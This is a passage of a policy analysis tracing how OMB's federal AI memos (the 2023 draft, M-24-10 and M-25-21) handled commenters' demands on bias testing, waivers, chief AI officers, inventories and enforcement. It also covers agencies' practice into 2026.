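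OMB kept the duty to document provenance because research had shown that flawed training data affects how AI performs later. It pointed out that an agency unable to get the data could rely on "sufficient descriptive information" from the vendor, which the draft had already allowed. But OMB dropped two items from the documentation list, on whether the data came from a reliable source and on how the agency limited errors, including errors from training on AI-generated data.

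Vendors gained more from a new sentence on testing. Under it, an agency without access to the code, model or data must test the AI in other ways, such as sending it queries and studying the answers, or giving test data to the vendor and getting results back. In the second method, the vendor runs the test. Under the memo's purchasing advice, agencies should also make sure that vendors do not train their systems on the test data.

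### Testing for bias

An agency can hardly tell whether its AI treats racial groups differently without data on people's race. CDT and Stanford RegLab both cited a review in which 21 of 25 agencies reported problems with demographic data when planning their work on equity. CDT added that some officials preferred not to know about bias because knowing might expose their agency to lawsuits. It wanted OMB to be more flexible in interpreting the Privacy Act and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to get OMB's clearance before collecting information from the public. CDT also suggested advice on estimating race from surnames and addresses when records lack it.

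EPIC saw a danger in collecting more data, and wanted agencies to use data on race, sex, religion and similar traits only when "strictly necessary" for a lawful purpose that benefits the people concerned. The two positions may be compatible, since a bias test could meet that standard. Some commenters also opposed any wider duty to collect and store such data. OMB said changes to its guidance on the two laws were outside the memo's scope. It also said it had refocused the memo on data to which agencies have "ready access", but the final text does not contain that limit. The text still tells agencies to assess whether the AI's performance differs significantly across demographic groups, so an agency with no demographic data has no obvious way to comply.

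Commenters also disagreed about what an agency should do when it finds a disparity. The draft said that agencies "should not use" a tool if they could not adequately mitigate a significant disparity. Stanford RegLab objected that the existing system might have a larger disparity, which would remain if the agency rejected the AI. CDT wanted agencies or vendors to look for a less discriminatory version of the algorithm, citing computer scientists who find that an equally accurate one almost always exists. Even a tool that satisfied Stanford RegLab by improving on current practice could fail CDT's test if a less discriminatory version existed.

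OMB adopted neither proposal. Under the final memo, an agency must stop using AI for decisions if it cannot adequately mitigate the risk of unlawful discrimination against protected classes. This changes the draft's "should" to "must" but covers fewer disparities, because many harmful disparities are not illegal. Agencies must still mitigate disparities that cause harmful bias or reduce equity, but the memo no longer says they should stop using the AI if they fail.

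### Consulting the public and federal workers

Stanford RegLab feared that consultation would become a veto, because the draft said agencies "must consider not deploying the AI" after negative feedback, and any large group will include someone who objects. RegLab also doubted the value of consulting the public about document scanners, or tax evaders about software that detects tax evasion.

OMB clarified that negative feedback does not require an agency to stop. Under the final memo, an agency should not use the AI if it concludes from the feedback that the AI would do more harm than good. Because the agency decides this itself, critics can delay a project or embarrass the agency but cannot block the project. For anti-fraud and police work, the memo suggests consulting a representative group when it would be impractical to consult the people targeted.

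OMB was less helpful about the Paperwork Reduction Act. In a footnote to the draft, it told agencies they did not have to choose a form of consultation that required clearance under the Act. Stanford RegLab asked for firmer guidance, but in the final footnote OMB only encourages agencies to ask it whether they need clearance.

Advocates for federal workers wanted agencies to consult employees and their unions before deciding to buy AI and again before choosing a vendor, and to bargain with them at several stages. OMB added that employees can be among the affected groups an agency must consult, and that agencies should meet their existing bargaining obligations. It did not set the milestones these commenters had requested. It also refused to presume that agencies would do AI work with their own staff whenever feasible, calling such a rule "impractical and intrusive".

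### Proposed bans

Some groups doubted that any set of practices could make certain uses acceptable. EPIC argued that emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and one-to-many facial recognition are inherently flawed. It said researchers had repeatedly disproved the premise of emotion recognition, that emotions are universal and faces reliably reveal them. Biometric categorisation is meant to infer traits such as sexuality or terrorist leanings from a person's features, which EPIC called "digital phrenology". One-to-many facial recognition intrudes on millions of people to search for one suspect. EPIC cited false match rates up to 100 times as high for people of colour as for people of Eastern European descent.

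Commenters also asked OMB to ban predictive policing, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it. The main objection, as the ACLU explained, was that these systems learn from arrest records that reflect heavier policing of communities of colour. The Center for American Progress (2023) proposed more generally that government should use AI only if it is "effective, safe, and nondiscriminatory".

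OMB refused any ban, saying that the memo addressed these concerns while leaving room for beneficial uses. This is a reasonable answer on emotion recognition. If EPIC is right about the science, an honest real-world test will show that the tool does not work, and the agency should not use it. The answer is weaker on one-to-many facial recognition, because a more accurate system can intrude even more on privacy. The remaining check is the rule that benefits must meaningfully outweigh risks, and the agency that wants the system decides whether they do.

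OMB responded to concern about facial recognition. The ACLU had counted at least six Black people whom police wrongfully arrested and jailed after faulty matches. Some of these cases came from Detroit, whose police the memo does not bind, but the ACLU also cited evidence about federal agencies. Congress's auditors had examined seven federal law enforcement agencies and found that all seven began using facial recognition without requiring staff to train in it. OMB extended the list of uses it presumes to be rights-impacting and added advice on buying systems that identify people by their faces, irises, fingerprints or gait. It encourages agencies to consider whether the developer collected images lawfully and with appropriate consent, and to request evidence that the system matches identities accurately. Agencies may ignore this advice, but they must still follow the minimum practices if the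 system is rights-impacting.

### The deadline and a single approval

Many commenters told OMB that agencies could not apply all these practices by 1 August 2024. They also pointed out that OMB's separate rules on AI contracts were not due until September. OMB moved the deadline to 1 December, which gave agencies about eight months from the final memo instead of four. The compliance plans, which were meant to help agencies meet the deadline, were due in late September, so the change also meant they would come before it.

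Commenters also wanted to spare vendors from proving the same things to every agency. Some proposed a common form that any agency would accept, or a central approval through FedRAMP, the cloud security programme. OMB refused to use FedRAMP because the programme checks security controls that apply broadly, while the risks of AI depend on how each agency uses it. A single FedRAMP approval of a text summariser could cover every agency, but it would not establish whether the tool was safe to use on veterans' benefit claims.

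That reasoning applies to impact assessments and real-world tests, but less to facts about the product itself, such as where the training data came from, because these are the same for every buyer. CDT, which was not a vendor, also wanted vendors to answer a standard questionnaire about their data, accuracy rates and outcomes for marginalised groups. OMB promised that an interagency council would share templates, examples of key documents and technical information on testing. The templates could reduce the repetition, but the final memo does not require an agency to accept a form that a vendor has completed for another agency.

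## Who would enforce the rules, and how long did they last?

### The CAIO as judge

Under the draft, an agency's own CAIO would decide most questions about whether the agency had to follow the minimum practices. A CAIO could rebut the presumption that a listed use affected rights or safety, which would free that use from every practice. A CAIO could also waive one or more practices for AI that did affect rights or safety. To do so, the CAIO would have to find in writing, based on a risk assessment, that following the practice would on balance leave people less safe or their rights less secure, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". One waiver could cover a group of closely related applications.

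The CAIO had to report either decision to OMB within 30 days but did not need its consent. On paper, an extension was harder to get than a waiver, because the agency had to apply to OMB with a detailed justification and a plan for complying. An extension was also temporary, while a waiver lasted as long as the agency used the AI, though the CAIO had to reassess it if conditions changed significantly.

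Some power to waive makes sense, because switching off software that detects leaks in a dam, for example, might be more dangerous than running it before the agency finishes its impact assessment. The second ground for a waiver is looser, because an official under pressure to deliver a project could call almost any delay an impediment. CAIOs would often face that pressure, since their duties included advocating the benefits of AI within the agency and to the public.

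EPIC expected agencies and contractors to read the two categories narrowly, and it feared that agencies would grant waivers liberally. It asked for independent oversight of decisions about which AI fell into the categories. The Brennan Center wanted tighter standards for waivers and someone to supervise their use. CDT asked OMB to clarify when a chief AI officer could grant a waiver and to make the process more transparent.

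In January 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and eight other groups, including the Center for American Progress, combined their requests in CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum*. They wanted a strong presumption against waivers, with time limits and yearly reviews for any that were granted and a high bar for those covering several systems at once. They also wanted to bar agencies from waiving certain key practices. Some of the groups wanted civil-rights offices to take part in waiver decisions, and a yearly report on whether agencies were granting waivers appropriately. The Brennan Center went furthest, proposing an outside body modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes.

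### OMB's answer on waivers and extensions

According to OMB, commenters worried about the CAIO's discretion had suggested publishing waivers, reviewing them periodically, limiting their duration or abolishing them. OMB adopted the first two ideas. From 1 December 2024, each agency had to certify every year that its waivers were still valid and publish a summary of each one with its justification. An agency with no waivers had to say so publicly. The same rules applied to determinations that an AI use presumed to affect rights or safety did not actually do so. CAIOs could not delegate either type of decision.

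Publication is probably the more useful of the two checks. In certification, the agency that granted a waiver reviews its own decision, and nothing in M-24-10 stops it from reaffirming that decision every year. A published justification at least gives journalists, Congress and advocacy groups something to challenge. But agencies had to publish only what law and government-wide policy allowed, and law-enforcement agencies, whose waivers would worry these groups most, have the most grounds for withholding information.

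The draft memo required only that extensions have a "limited and defined duration". In the final memo, OMB capped them at one year, ruled out renewals and required agencies to apply before 15 October 2024. An agency could not get an extension for a use of AI that it started after that date, so it could avoid a required practice only through a waiver or a finding that the use was not covered.

The final memo also made extensions harder to see. The draft would have had agencies report both waivers and extensions in their inventories. The final memo called for a separate public summary of waivers but didn't mention extensions in its reporting rules, though OMB could still ask agencies to report them in its yearly instructions.

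### The CAIO's standing in the agency

The draft required chief AI officers at CFO Act agencies to have coordinating AI, promoting it and managing its risks as their "primary role". The final memo, M-24-10, changed this to "a primary role" and added chief information officers to its examples of officials who could take the job. A chief information officer runs an agency's entire technology operation, so AI could become one large duty among several.

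Some commenters had asked for the opposite, accepting that an existing official might have to double as CAIO at first, but only until the agency could set up an AI office with its own leader. Others wanted CAIOs at agencies with major law-enforcement work to have expertise in civil rights. OMB refused to add qualifications, saying that agencies differed too much in size, budget and mission. It did not explain why it changed "primary role" to "a primary role". Agencies short of senior AI staff had reason to want the change and could have asked for it privately.

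OMB also reduced the minimum number of AI Governance Board meetings from four a year to two. The new wording requires the full board to attend, including the deputy secretary, so OMB may have accepted fewer meetings in exchange for having senior officials at each one. OMB also added legal officials to the board and encouraged agencies to consult outside experts.

Inspectors general investigate their own agencies, so a CAIO who controlled an inspector general's AI tools would be supervising an office meant to oversee the CAIO. OMB answered the comment on this point by citing a general statement in the memo that all officials keep their existing authorities. That probably protects an inspector general's independence, but it leaves unclear who would grant a waiver for the inspector general's own AI. Both versions of the memo also suggest that agencies consider giving the inspector general's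 office a seat on the governance board.

### What OMB could do to an agency

Agencies would do most of the enforcement themselves. Officials were to use existing controls wherever possible, such as the Authorization to Operate, the formal approval a federal information system needs before it goes into service. A security official could refuse approval to AI that lacked an impact assessment. Agencies would also have to document how they applied the practices and show OMB on request.

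EPIC had warned OMB against putting the memo into effect without a way to make agencies comply. Some commenters wanted OMB to link budget approvals to compliance and to make agencies prove that they were spending dedicated money solely on managing AI risk. OMB declined to commit to either condition. It gave up little formal power by declining, because it still reviews agencies' budgets every year and can raise AI then. But a known penalty might have helped a CAIO in arguments with colleagues who wanted to launch a system on time.

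The public had even less power to enforce the rules. OMB says in a footnote to M-24-10 that the memo creates no rights or obligations for the public. Someone who lost a benefit because of untested AI might have a claim under another law, but probably could not sue over a breach of the memo.

### What agencies should disclose

Even if outsiders could not enforce the rules, they could monitor agencies, mainly through the yearly inventories. CDT wanted a mandatory field stating whether each use affected rights or safety, with a justification. The nine groups' paper asked for much more detail: each system's inputs and outputs, the agency's goal and how it measures success, and who uses the system and for how long. CDT also wanted one searchable inventory for the whole government, with an archive so that readers could see changes. EPIC proposed a list of abandoned or non-compliant systems to keep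 agencies from buying systems that others had rejected.

Other commenters feared that publishing inventories, strategies and compliance plans would help attackers find targets. OMB replied that the AI in Government Act requires agencies to publish their compliance plans, and that existing procedures let agencies withhold sensitive material from the other documents. This seems a reasonable balance for a short description of a system's purpose, but the risk is greater with source code and training data, which some commenters wanted agencies to publish for every system.

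OMB refused to make the inventory rules stricter, citing laws that already limit what agencies may release, such as those on classified and personal information. It also rejected a proposal to name the official responsible for each part of a compliance plan, because the names would soon be out of date. The final memo does tell agencies to identify which listed uses affect rights or safety, which is close to CDT's mandatory field. It does not require an agency to justify deciding that an unlisted purpose affects neither rights nor safety.

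OMB made a larger change for AI that agencies leave out of their inventories. The draft required only the Defense Department to provide summary figures on such uses, and only to OMB, but the final memo required any agency with unlisted uses to publish yearly totals, including how many affected rights or safety and whether those uses followed the minimum practices. Data & Society, a research institute, had asked for this kind of summary. Readers could learn from the totals that an agency was keeping many risky systems off its public list, but not what those systems did. The totals excluded AI in national security systems because the memo did not cover it.

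OMB also added a requirement that agencies share AI code, which it attributed to comments on open-source software. If the AI was in active use, agencies had to share the code written specially for them, including models and their weights, and publish it as open source. The four exceptions were for legal restrictions, risks to security or people's rights, contractual obligations, and risks to the agency's own operations. Under the contract exception, an agency can avoid sharing code by signing a contract that forbids it. OMB encouraged agencies to buy custom AI on terms that would allow release, but did not require it.

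### One year under M-24-10

Agencies had until 27 May 2024 to appoint their chief AI officers. Their first yearly certifications of waivers and determinations were due on 1 December, seven weeks before the next president took office.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 when he returned to office in January 2025. The revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, so M-24-10 remained in place for the time being, as Brookings pointed out in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise M-24-10 to fit a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI, as Akin Gump explained in *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

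OMB could not withdraw M-24-10 without replacing it. The AI in Government Act of 2020 still required a memo on agencies' use of AI, periodic updates to it and public compliance plans, and the Advancing American AI Act still required inventories. Only Congress could repeal those statutes. In a footnote to the new memo, OMB cites the 2020 Act as the law that "required the issuance of this memorandum". The CAIO posts came specifically from the revoked order, so the new administration had more freedom over them. It kept them, relying on Executive Order 14179 and the 2020 order on trustworthy AI, which was still in force.

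### The replacement memo

On 3 April 2025 OMB's new director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-25-21, which rescinded M-24-10. The minimum practices had been binding for four months. An agency with a full year's extension never had to meet them. The AI strategies that M-24-10 required had been due six days before it was rescinded.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) combines the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into one, high-impact AI. This category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights, access to important services, health and safety, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies had to document seven minimum practices for such AI by 3 April 2026 or safely stop using it. This kept the shutdown rule, whose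 legal basis one commenter had questioned in 2023, in place under a new president.

| Disputed point | Draft memo (2023) | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAIO's main job at CFO Act agencies | AI is the "primary role" | AI is "a primary role" | No such rule |
| Governance board meetings | At least quarterly | At least twice a year | No set frequency |
| Who may decide that a presumed use is not covered | CAIO | CAIO, who may not delegate | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the CAIO |
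| Waivers | Last as long as the AI's use | Certified yearly, summarised publicly, not delegable | The same as M-24-10 |
| Extensions | No maximum length | One year, not renewable | None |
| Totals for AI left out of inventories | From the Defense Department to OMB | Published by every agency with such uses | No such rule |
| Custom AI code | No duty to share | Share within government and publish, with exceptions | Share within government; publish "where practicable", with exceptions |

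M-25-21 left the waiver rules, which advocates had attacked most in 2023, almost unchanged, but it loosened the rules on determinations. Under M-24-10, a CAIO who removed a presumed use from the category had to send OMB the evidence within 30 days. Under the main text of M-25-21, a lower-ranking official can make that decision in writing, and OMB sees it only on request. However, a summary table at the end of the memo still lists determinations among the things agencies must report to OMB directly. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination, but it is now easier for an agency to classify a system as low-risk than to waive a safeguard. That makes EPIC's worry about narrow readings of the categories more pressing than its worry about waivers.

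SIIA had also complained that the definitions and the lists used different tests, and OMB resolved this by applying the narrower test to both. AI used for a listed purpose is now presumed to be high-impact only if it is a principal basis for the decision. The new list has 15 entries. It keeps crime forecasting, one-to-many biometric identification and benefit decisions, but has no entry for several purposes in the 2023 draft, including detecting emotions and deciding child custody. AI used for those purposes can still be high-impact if it meets the definition.

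Agencies no longer have to tell people when AI results in an adverse decision, let them opt for a human instead, or test whether performance differs across demographic groups. They must still offer a human review and an appeal "when appropriate", and they must look for effects that may violate civil-rights law. In a change that favours critics of AI hype, every impact assessment must now compare the AI's expected benefit with the agency's existing process, even where the agency can quantify the benefit. CDT had asked for much the same comparison in 2023.

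Pilot projects are exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the CAIO certifies them. The agency must still let people choose whether to take part where possible, and apply the practices where practicable. OMB set no maximum size or length, so a large trial that an agency keeps extending could remain exempt from most of the rules.

The administration presented the memo as a break with the past. In a White House statement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on needless bureaucracy and outdated procurement. An accompanying fact sheet, quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, recast CAIOs as "change agents and AI advocates". Yet MeriTalk also found that the memo closely followed the Biden administration's guidance, and Brookings saw continuity too. The memo did keep the structure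 of CAIOs, boards, inventories and waivers, but there is much less continuity for people subject to agencies' decisions, who have lost the notice and the opt-out.

### After the 2026 deadline

The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, has warned that agencies could end up governing high-risk AI differently, leaving people with uneven protection. M-25-21 makes this more likely by telling agencies to let officials at the "lowest appropriate level" identify and accept AI's risks. Two cases from the months after the April 2026 deadline give some idea of how agencies have used that freedom.

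M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening and hiring for federal jobs among its presumed high-impact purposes. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants, or checks quality before a job offer, probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The advice is consistent with M-25-21, which says that AI can form part of a high-impact process without being a principal basis for the decision. But if recruiters routinely accept the AI's assessment of each applicant instead of reaching their own judgment, the AI has become a principal basis in practice, and the agency should apply the safeguards.

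The second concerns the lack of an AI governance board at the Small Business Administration (SBA). OMB had required the SBA, as a CFO Act agency, to have a board since May 2024, and M-25-21 renewed the requirement with a July 2025 deadline. In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general reported that it still needed a board, a strategy for generative AI and better classification of its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The SBA may be worse than most agencies, since Congress and its auditors had already criticised it over AI. Still, OMB's oversight had not secured a board there in more than two years, and it was the inspector general who reported the failure.
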